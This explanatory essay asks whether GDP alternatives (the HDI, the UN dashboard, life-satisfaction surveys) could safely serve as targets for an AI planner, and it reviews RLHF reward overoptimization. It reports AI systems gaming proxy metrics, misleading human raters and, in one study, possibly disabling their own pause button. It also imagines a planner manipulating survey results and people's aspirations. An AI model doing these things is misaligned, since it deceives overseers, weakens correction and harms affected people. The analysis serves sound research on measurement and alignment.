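If no single measure can replace GDP, the commission could use several, combining income, health and schooling into a composite index or reading thirty figures side by side on a dashboard. Either would leave fewer valuable things unmeasured. Whether that is enough depends on what remains unmeasured and how hard the planner optimizes the indicators.

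### The Human Development Index

The best-known composite index draws on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argues that societies should judge progress by people's capabilities, or what they are able to do and be. Income is only a means to these capabilities, and someone who uses a wheelchair may need more of it than others to get around equally well. Reported satisfaction can mislead because people who have long been poor or oppressed often learn to expect little. Choice also matters, since someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving but could eat more.

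Sen left the list of important capabilities to public debate. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten, including bodily health, relationships with others, play and political participation. She holds that a society cannot make up for denying people one of them by providing more of another.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. UNDP calls it a "multidimensional capabilities index", but it covers only long life, knowledge and income. It also measures what people have attained, which may differ from what they were free to choose. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the minimum and maximum of each scale.

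| Indicator | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years |
| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 |

A country's score on each indicator is its distance from the bottom of the scale divided by the scale's length. Income enters as a logarithm, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person. The two schooling scores are averaged to give one for education, and then

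HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the geometric mean of a country's scores for health, education and income. Benin scored 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550 in 2023, so its HDI was 0.515. Until 2010, UNDP added the three scores and divided by three, so a gain of 0.1 in one always made up for a loss of 0.1 in another. With a geometric mean, the same loss lowers the index more when the score is already low, and a zero in any dimension makes the index zero.

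The HDI provides information that income does not. Brunei's income per person is above the $75,000 limit, yet the country ranks 51 places lower on the HDI than on income, according to UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025).

The commission would learn very little about its plan from the Human Development Index (HDI), though. Suppose the country has an income of $50,000 per person, a life expectancy of 82, 16 years of expected schooling and 13 years of average schooling. Its HDI is 0.923. If the plan raises income ninefold and life expectancy to 140 but leaves schooling unchanged, the HDI rises to 0.957. A modest plan that raised income to $75,000 and life expectancy to 85 would get the same score, because the index caps income and life expectancy at those values.

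An advantage of these caps is that, once a planner reaches them, it gains nothing by sacrificing anything else for more income or longer life. But it also has no reason to protect income or life expectancy above the caps. In a country with a life expectancy of 90 and income below its cap, a plan that shortened everyone's life by five years and raised income slightly would count as progress.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, this was the slowest progress since the index began. At that pace the world would reach "very high" human development, a score of 0.800, around 2060 instead of 2030. The report also introduced an index of people's relationship with nature. Countries with low and very high HDIs score almost the same on this index (0.62 and 0.61), so reviewers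 who looked only at the HDI would learn almost nothing about that relationship.

### Prices hidden in the index

Any index that combines income with life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated this price as the extra income that would keep a country's HDI unchanged if its life expectancy fell by one year. In the version of the HDI introduced in 2010, the price was about $9,000 per person per year in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents per person per year but shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's HDI.

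The method is easy to apply to today's formula. For small changes, the price of a year of life is

income × ln(income ÷ 100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20).

This gives about $340 for Benin and $5,000 for the commission's country, or roughly a tenth of income in both. The Zimbabwean figure was so extreme partly because the country's income was near the bottom of the scale, where even a few cents raised the income score considerably. The present scale avoids that case, but under the index a year of life is still worth about fifteen times as much in the richer country.

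The Human Development Index (HDI) also puts an implicit monetary value on schooling. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) found that the 2010 version valued an extra year of schooling at many times what it adds to earnings. He proposed a different index. In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, another economist agreed that Ravallion's index has more sensible trade-offs but found that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

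Francisco Rodríguez defended the HDI by arguing that trade-offs are not relevant to it and that calculating them is even "incorrect". Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez had himself treated trade-offs as relevant when he criticized the old HDI for keeping them constant. Rodríguez's position is more plausible when the index only ranks countries, since nobody is then giving up years of life for income to raise a country's score. It fails once a planner maximizes the index, because the planner will make any trade-off that raises the score. A commission that adopted the HDI would be approving the income value it places on a year of life, whether or not the members had calculated that value.

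### The United Nations dashboard

A dashboard avoids such prices by not combining its indicators. *Counting What Counts*, published in May 2026, proposes one with 31 indicators in four components. The report comes from the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, which the Secretary-General appointed in May 2025.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
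|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, homicides, clean water |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, poverty, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Natural assets, trust in other people, confidence in the civil service |

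Life satisfaction is one of the 14 indicators of current well-being. Nearly half of the 31 indicators come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries could start using them soon.

The group acknowledges that a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. It therefore recommends developing a few headline numbers to publish alongside GDP, but its members could not agree on any. It offers two illustrations. One adjusts household income per person up or down according to whether inequality is below or above a fixed reference level. The other makes the same adjustment, then reduces the result if health, the environment or some other dimension falls short of a benchmark, such as the median. The group says that nobody has yet estimated suitable weights for most of these dimensions, and it calls the HDI's equal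 weights "essentially arbitrary".

Under the second illustration, a planner could simply bring each dimension up to its benchmark. After that, only more income or less inequality would raise the score.

The dashboard's 31 indicators also leave out free elections, a free press and freedom of speech. During the group's consultations, many participants warned against politically sensitive indicators. The group says that torture and forced disappearances cannot meaningfully be reduced to metrics, and wants legal commitments and qualitative monitoring to cover them. That is sensible for a government that people can watch, but a planner that saw only the dashboard could abolish elections without worsening any indicator.

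Governments can adapt the indicators to their own priorities. In a commentary summarized by the UN, the International Institute for Sustainable Development stresses the need to balance this flexibility against comparability between countries. Flexibility could also let a government, or a planner advising it, choose the indicators on which its plan does best. The expert group expects AI to affect every area of its framework and asks statisticians to keep revising the framework, though several of the indicators currently appear two to four years late.

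Dashboards are useful to human governments partly because they expose conflicts between goals. If incomes rise while the air gets dirtier, voters can argue about whether the trade-off is worth it. A capable planner might avoid such arguments by finding a plan that improves all 31 indicators at the expense of things they don't measure. The dashboard would then show the commission only improvements, just as it would if the plan were excellent.

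### Nine goods out of ten

A small calculation shows when adding indicators helps. Suppose ten goods matter and share a budget. If xᵢ is the amount of good i, then 2^(x₁) + … + 2^(x₁₀) can be at most 100, and no amount can fall below zero. Society starts with 3 of each good.

Suppose the planner maximizes the nine goods that have indicators. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the unmeasured good falls to zero, where it still uses 1 unit of the budget because 2⁰ = 1. The other nine share the remaining 99 units, so each gets 11 and reaches about 3.46. The table shows the results for different numbers of measured goods, with total value taken as the sum of the ten goods' values in one column and as their product in the other.

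| Goods the planner maximizes | Amount of each | Value if goods add up | Value if goods multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 3.00 | 30.0 | 59,049 |
| 1 | 6.51 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 21.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 3.61 | 28.9 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 31.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 33.2 | about 164,000 |

If the values of the ten goods are added together, more of one can make up for less of another, so each new indicator helps. A planner that maximizes nine of the goods leaves society slightly better off than before, but one that maximizes eight does not, even though eight indicators cover 80% of what matters. A poorer society that started with 2 of each good, worth 20 in total, would gain even if the planner measured only five.

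If the values of the goods are multiplied together, losing any one of them makes the rest worthless. Going from one indicator to nine then achieves nothing. Nussbaum's view of her ten capabilities is close to this, since she denies that more of one can compensate for the absence of another. The HDI's geometric mean treats its three dimensions the same way, but the index gives no weight to anything outside them.

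Dashboards therefore help when other goods can replace the missing one, but fail when it is essential. Most real goods are probably harder to replace than a single kind of entertainment, which a country could lose with little harm, and easier to replace than close relationships. The commission can judge how replaceable a good is only if it can identify that good.

### Gaming the Doing Business index

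So far the planner has raised the indicators honestly. The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked about 190 countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, shows that people can also manipulate a composite index that governments care about.

India set out to reach the top 50 of the World Bank's Doing Business index, and climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could raise the rank of the whole country. Some of India's reforms, such as a new bankruptcy law, applied nationwide, so the climb partly reflected real change. However, the index measured what the rules required more than what companies experienced. The economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the time that procedures legally required with the time that companies in many countries said they took, and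 found that the legal time was a poor guide to the reported time.

People inside the Bank also tampered with the index. A 2021 investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that staff changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders, at a time when the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries, including China. Staff considered changing the method, then altered data in three of the index's ten areas. As a result, China ranked 78th, as it had the year before, instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her role. The Bank's own review had found that other altered data lowered Azerbaijan from 28th to 34th in the 2020 edition. The Bank abolished the index in September 2021.

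A composite index has many components in which someone can make a small change. China's rank could be altered without inventing a dramatic figure, and readers who saw the same rank two years in a row had no reason to be suspicious. The irregularities came to light after people inside the Bank who understood the data reported them. The commission would need statisticians who understood its indicators well enough to check them and who did not depend on the planner's success.

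### Measures designed for AI

Several researchers have proposed better targets for AI than profit or GDP. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, build a "Human Impact Scorecard" from Sen's and Nussbaum's work. It lists the capabilities relevant to a particular use of AI, such as diagnosing eye disease, with numbers or descriptions for each. This is practical when a hospital is choosing between two products, because the purpose of medicine narrows the list. The commission's plan would change work, family life and cities together, so no single purpose narrows the list.

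Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They add the six scores using weights that sum to 1, then divide the improvement by its cost to get a "return on flourishing". For the AI system itself, they suggest an objective of the form

R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is a conventional goal such as profit, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. As production becomes abundant, β would approach 1.

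In a weighted sum, as in the ten-goods example, enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. Ruan and colleagues recognize this weakness and add conditions. A project should expand only if no dimension falls below an agreed threshold, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under other reasonable weights, and no feasible alternative does better. They imagine a company where AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12% while workers lose autonomy and meaning. Despite its financial success, the project would not automatically pass. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, a companion paper, also rules out trade-offs below critical thresholds.

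These conditions make the proposal much safer than its formula alone, but they protect only what somebody measures. Because surveys are slow and costly, Ruan and colleagues want to supplement them with figures that organizations already collect, such as divorce and birth rates for relationships. But a planner could lower the divorce rate by making divorce illegal. They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and they say it is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward function. They suggest pilots that compare business units adopting AI at different times. The commission could pilot parts of its plan this way, but not the whole plan, because it has no second country to try it in.

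Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid listing the ingredients of a good life. Their AI system tries to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. For each possible goal g, it estimates the probability p(g) that a person who pursued the goal would achieve it. With the settings Heitzig and Potham use in their test, the person's power is

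W = log₂ Σ p(g)².

Someone who can choose with certainty among eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, so the measure rewards reliable control. The estimates allow for human error, which discourages the system from offering more options than people can handle. When the system combines people's power, it gives extra weight to those who have little. No gain to a person who already has at least one bit can justify taking away someone else's last choice between two options.

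Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from part of it. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. It also maximized "softly", choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best one. They hope this will limit the damage to aspects of power that their measure misses.

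This measure is closer to Sen's approach than the HDI is, because it considers what people could do. But Sen cares about lives that people have reason to value, whereas this measure treats every possible goal alike. It could rate a society highly because people there had many trivial options. It would also miss goods that matter partly because nobody can bring them about at will, such as being loved.

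Heitzig and Potham also found behaviour that should worry a reviewer. The system might mislead people about what others will do if the false belief helps them reach their goals, and it might disable its own pause button if it judged itself very helpful. It might also make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects would be undesirable, since each would occur only when it increased total human power, but they call for independent attempts to find failures. A further difficulty for the commission is that the planner would estimate people's power from its own model of a world they cannot picture.

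### Limits on harm

David Dalrymple, who developed the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, suggests a more modest use of measurement. His 2022 proposal, which builds on Drexler's open agency model, puts forward the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that people can specify a set of understandable limits that an AI system can feasibly keep to, and that a system that keeps to all of them is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He compares this to an engineer who knows nothing about music but can still protect a concert audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

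The ten-goods example gives this idea some support. Suppose total value is the product of the goods and the planner still maximizes only nine of them, but a limit stops the tenth from falling below 1, a third of its starting amount. Total value then rises from 59,049 to about 68,300 instead of falling to zero. Society only needs to notice when the tenth good is running low, not measure it precisely or decide how much of it would be best. The level of the limit matters, however, because the planner would have every reason to reduce the good to that level. With a limit of 0.5, total value would fall to about 34,900.

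Somebody still has to think of the tenth good before setting a limit on it. Dalrymple's hypothesis makes this easier by concentrating on catastrophes, which people may be able to list more completely than the ingredients of a good life. Limits on deaths, poisoned air or the loss of human control over weapons would exclude many terrible plans. But they would still allow a plan that left everyone healthy but lonely, and they would not help the commission choose among the plans that met every limit. If the commission then picked the one with the highest GDP, the planner would again gain by sacrificing any good that had no limit.

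## Survey evidence on reported life satisfaction

Most of the indices described so far require somebody to decide in advance which goods matter. Life satisfaction surveys leave that decision to the respondents. In one common version, the Cantril ladder, interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on, from 0 to 10. Someone who lives for music and someone who lives for their grandchildren can both answer without anyone needing a theory of which life is better.

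Prati and Senik (2026) report in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that 85% of the OECD countries with a national well-being framework already include life satisfaction in it. The measure is even more appealing to a commission that cannot picture the society it is voting on, because a life satisfaction forecast of 9.1 looks like the future residents' own judgment of the plan.

### What the answers predict

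Many economists distrust numerical ratings of life satisfaction because happiness has no unit, so a 7 out of 10 is not a measurement in the way 7 kilograms is. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether such ratings predict what people do. They used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. Participants rated their satisfaction with their home, job, partner or health, and only about 2% failed to answer. Kaiser and Oswald then checked who moved house, changed jobs, separated or went to hospital in the following year.

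People with lower ratings were more likely to do each of these things, and the probability fell fairly steadily as satisfaction rose. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted the event better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education and marital status, but the margins were mostly small. The largest relative gap was for British job changes, where the rating explained 4.4% of the variation and the set of facts explained 2.0%.

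These ratings concerned parts of life, while the commission's forecast concerns life as a whole. There is some evidence for whole-life ratings too. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive of Their Behavior* describes a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years. Kaiser and Oswald's test also depends on people being able to leave. If the plan made it hard to change jobs or partners, dissatisfied people would stay, and the commission could no longer check the ratings against behaviour in this way.

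Egypt and Tunisia are the best-known case in which life evaluations showed discontent that GDP did not. The polling company Gallup classes people as "thriving" if they rate their present life at 7 or higher on the ladder and expect to rate it at 8 or higher in five years. Clifton and Morales's *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains* reports that the thriving share in Egypt fell by 17 percentage points between 2005 and 2010, to 12%. In Tunisia it fell from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010. USSEE's *Growth of GDP and Discontent in Egypt and Tunisia* reports that GDP per person rose between 2005 and 2010 from $4,762 to $6,367 in Egypt and from $7,182 to $9,489 in Tunisia. Mass protests brought down both governments in early 2011.

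Analysts noticed this pattern after the protests, so it does not prove that falling scores predict revolutions. Clifton and Morales reported a similarly low level in Morocco, where the king stayed in power. The thriving measure also includes expectations, so part of the fall may reflect lost hope rather than worse daily lives. Even so, a reviewer who looked only at GDP would have thought both countries were doing well.

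### Choosing something other than satisfaction

If people wanted only satisfaction, they would always choose the option they expected to satisfy them most. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* with 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, people compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep with one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6. They said which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

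Across all the scenarios, respondents' choices matched their expected well-being 83% of the time. In the Denver sample, choices matched expected life satisfaction more often (89%) than they matched the answers to either of two questions about happiness (83% each).

Among the Cornell students who expected the two jobs to differ in happiness, 23% thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but chose the better-paid one, and only 1% did the reverse. Students were especially likely to choose against their expected happiness in decisions they considered typical of the important ones in their lives. For example, 35% expected to be happier following their passion but chose a more practical career path. Only 5% of choices between an apple and an orange went against expected happiness.

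Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status all helped to explain choices, even after controlling for the student's own happiness. But the student's own happiness was by far the best single predictor. It alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this to only 41%.

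The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the gap between choice and expected well-being. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap was about a third smaller. People who chose the better-paid job may also have been making a mistake. UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index* raises the possibility that researchers have instead misinterpreted what people want. The experiment cannot settle this, but choices made for purpose or family are hard to dismiss as mistakes.

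Life satisfaction is a good proxy for what people choose in everyday trade-offs. But a planner that maximized it would have no reason to stay within them. It could search for the rare policies that raise satisfaction while taking away purpose or control, and it might find many.

### Whether the steps are equal

An average of many people's answers is meaningful only if each step on the scale represents the same change in feeling and a given number means the same thing to different people and at different times. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out these two conditions.

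*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed how much depends on the first condition. Suppose two groups of 100 people say whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". In group A, 40 people are very happy, 20 pretty happy and 40 not too happy. In group B the numbers are 20, 70 and 10. Researchers have to give each answer a number to calculate averages, but only the order of the answers is known, so any increasing set of numbers would fit.

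| Numbers for "not too", "pretty" and "very" happy | Average of group A | Average of group B | Happier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | B |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | A |
| 0, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 2.9 | B |

Choosing the numbers is partly a moral decision. In the second row, the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" counts three times as much as the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy", which favours the group with more very happy people. The third row gives more weight to escaping unhappiness.

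A group with better answers at every level may not be happier on average, because people who give the same answer can feel very different. *Is Mexico really the world's happiest country?* (Bond, 2014) gives an example in which two groups have equally many "not too happy" people, but the second has more "very happy" people. Any scoring that gives happier answers higher numbers puts the second group ahead. But if happiness follows a bell curve in each group, the second group's happiness must be more spread out, which makes its unhappy members more miserable. In this example, that makes the second group less happy on average, though stretching the top of the happiness scale puts it ahead again.

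In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied the argument to nine well-known findings and reversed them. In their ranking of 59 countries, Nigeria came first when they assumed that happiness was about as skewed as American wealth, with a few people far happier than the rest. It came last when they reversed the skew, so that a few people were far more miserable than the rest. Uzbekistan stayed in the top ten either way.

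Survey researchers reply that most of these relabellings are far-fetched. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the scale comes to equal steps, since it may never be exact. In new experiments for *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur found that most people's steps were nearly equal. They also recalculated the results of 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60% of the results could change direction if every increasing relabelling was allowed, but only about 25% could if the relabelling had to be plausible given how people use the scale. The most statistically certain results were the hardest to reverse.

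This reply is convincing for large differences. If the plan moved people up at every level of the scale, relabelling the answers could not turn an increase from 6.8 to 9.1 into a decrease. Relabelling would matter more if the commission had to choose between plans that scored 8.9 and 9.1. Reviewers could compare medians instead, since the middle person stays in the middle under any relabelling. But a planner that maximized the median could neglect almost half the population.

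Kaiser and Lepinteur's results are less reassuring about trade-offs, because even modest departures from equal steps between points on the scale greatly changed the estimated income needed to make up for unemployment. British officials rely on such trade-offs when they use the WELLBY (well-being-adjusted life year), a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year. The Treasury's 2021 guidance values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, the commission's forecast that 50 million people would each gain 2.3 points would be worth about £1.5 trillion a year. This calculation assumes that a move from 8 to 9 is worth as much as a move from 2 to 3.

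### Whether the scale changes over time

The commission's forecast covers thirty years, so it also depends on people continuing to use the scale the same way. Economists have argued about this for decades because of the Easterlin paradox. Richer people report higher satisfaction than poorer people in the same country, and people in richer countries report higher satisfaction than people in poorer ones. Yet average satisfaction in the United States and several other countries has stayed roughly flat over decades of economic growth. Some economists, including Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, dispute how general the pattern is.

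Easterlin's explanation is the hedonic treadmill, in which people's expectations rise with their incomes, so they do not become more satisfied. A rival explanation, rescaling, is that people do become more satisfied but also grade their lives more strictly. A simple formula shows how this could happen:

reported score = 10 × (h − w) ÷ (b − w),

where h is how good a person's life is, and w and b are the worst and best lives they consider possible. If w is 0, b is 10 and h is 7, the person reports a 7. If economic growth doubles both b and h, the person still reports a 7, though their life has become twice as good.

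Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, looked for signs of such stretching in German surveys from 1991 to 2022. In the example, an event that lowers h by 2, such as losing a job, lowers the reported score by two points before the scale stretches but by only one point afterwards. Harrison examined unemployment, bereavement and three changes in relationships, and found that their average effect on reported satisfaction had shrunk by about 35%. He calculates that happiness could be up to 50% higher than people report. He allowed for people's ages and for how common each event was, but other changes may have made the events easier to bear.

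Prati and Senik used people's memories instead. Suppose that people reported a 7 in 2000 and report a 7 again today, but now rate their life in 2000 as a 5. Their lives may have improved, so that a 7 now stands for a better life than it did then. After correcting for rescaling and errors of memory, Prati and Senik found that American well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly in line with GDP. Harrison points out that this result holds only if people's memories were biased in the same way throughout the period. Prati and Senik say that nobody has definitively distinguished rescaling from the treadmill, since both would produce a flat line in reported satisfaction.

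Rescaling can also hide a disaster. If a catastrophe makes people's idea of the best possible life more modest, their scores can stay the same while their lives get worse. Ukrainians' average reported satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite Russia's full-scale invasion in between, but Prati and Senik's corrected index shows a large fall. This is troubling for the commission because the same kind of question registered discontent in Egypt's growing economy but missed the effects of the war in Ukraine.

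### Contentment in bad conditions

Under both the treadmill explanation and rescaling, people have a true level of satisfaction. A different objection, which applies even if surveys measure that level perfectly, is that people with few options may come to want only what they can get, and then be sincerely satisfied.

The philosopher Jon Elster called such desires adaptive preferences and compared them to those of Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The fox changes his mind without noticing, and only because the grapes are out of reach. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic might. He doubted that a society should get credit for satisfying desires that it had shaped in this way.

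Sen raised a version of the same objection when he warned that poor and oppressed people learn to expect little. One of his examples is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, soon after the Bengal famine, in which widowers were far more likely than widows to describe their health as poor. Sen thought the widows had learned to see their poor health as normal, and he did not take their answers as evidence that they were healthier.

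A problem with this argument is that it lets outsiders overrule what people say about their own lives. Many disabled people, for example, say that their lives go well and resent the assumption that they have merely lowered their standards. Sen's example is persuasive because observers could compare the widows' answers with independent evidence about health and nutrition. The commission cannot make this comparison for goods it cannot recognize. If people in the reorganized country had stopped wanting something that the plan took away, their satisfaction would be sincere, but both they and the commission might be unable to name the loss.

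### Raising the average without improving lives

A planner could exploit each of these weaknesses. The table lists four methods and the kinds of survey question or record that might expose them.

| What the planner changes | Why the average rises | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirations | People imagine a more modest best possible life | Questions about past satisfaction or about fictional people |
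| Comparison groups | People compare themselves with others who are worse off | The same questions, together with data on whom people know and how much they earn |
| Who answers | Unhappy people leave or stop responding | Surveys that follow the same people, checked against a census |
| Mood | People feel better without any other change in their lives | Questions about purpose and control over life, if those answers fall |

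Lowering people's aspirations can greatly raise the satisfaction they report. In the formula above, someone with w at 0, b at 10 and h at 6.8 reports a 6.8. If the planner lowers b to about 7.5 without changing the person's life, the reported score rises to 9.1. Researchers could look for this effect by asking people in different decades to rate the same description of a fictional person. If the rating rose from 5 in one decade to 7 in the next, people would probably have become easier to please. But people may interpret the description differently as their own circumstances change, and few long-running surveys include such questions. After thirty years, many adults would also be too young to remember life before the plan.

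Changing comparison groups may work in a similar way. Prati and Senik describe a study of a New Zealand migration lottery in which successful applicants had much higher real incomes but did not report greater well-being. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, and comparison with richer neighbours could be one cause. Conversely, a planner could raise reported satisfaction by keeping people from learning about anyone who lives better. Existing surveys would detect this only if they asked about people's comparisons, and even then people could not report comparisons they had never had the chance to make.

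A planner could raise the average without influencing anyone's mind, by changing who answers the survey. Suppose 80% of the population would answer 8 and the rest 2, which gives the country's present average of 6.8. If the unhappy fifth emigrated or refused to take part, the average would rise to 8.0 without anyone's life improving. This is the easiest method to detect, because statisticians can follow the same people over time and compare the sample with a census. It is harder to say what they should conclude if the planner influences who is born. Policies that led to more births of children with cheerful temperaments would raise the average over thirty years, and the surveys would still be accurate.

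Altering mood directly, for instance with a drug, is the hardest case to judge. Surveys of mood would record the improvement, and it would be real, as it is when medicine relieves depression. Benjamin and colleagues' additional questions could help if people reported less purpose or control, but a drug strong enough to raise satisfaction might raise those ratings too. High ratings may therefore mean that someone has learned how to produce them. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings face a milder version of this problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is the extreme version.

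## AI systems trained on human approval

For years, chatbot developers have trained models to produce the kinds of answers that users and paid raters say they like. This is a small-scale version of the commission's problem, because approval stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer was good for the person who asked. In some experiments, researchers know the right answer, so they can see when approval stops tracking it.

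### How ratings become a score

Developers start with a language model that can already write answers. People read pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b))),

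where a and b are the two answers' scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points gives A a chance of about 88%.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Developers now also use other signals, such as tests of whether an answer is correct.

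### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of increasing optimization pressure. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models against those smaller models. As optimization increased, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

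For best-of-n sampling, a simple formula fitted the results:

gold score = d × (α − βd).

d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to its starting value of 0 when d reaches 5. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The decline was more gradual under reinforcement learning.

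They attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the search leaves the range where the measure was reliable. For example, if longer answers in the training data are usually better, the reward model may give its highest scores to extremely long answers, which nobody wants.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models predicted the choices barely better than chance. The commission has no comparisons from the society it is voting on. More encouragingly, a language model with five times as many parameters did not exploit its reward model any more than a smaller one did. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model strategically.

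Later research has found the same pattern in other settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that it also occurs in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a reward model. The errors can be quite arbitrary. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

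The size of the problem depends on what the score covers. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Rewards that took the answer itself into account produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

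The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers not to rely on a high score and to check the finished system with separate human judgments, among other tests. The human check works when people can recognize a bad answer. Gao and colleagues could not test whether people can, because their gold score came from a model, and they acknowledge that their experiment leaves out mistakes by human raters.

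### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human raters. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The raters then judged output from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

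Training made evaluators approve more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The table covers two ways of training the question-answering model and one way of training the programming model. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
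|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

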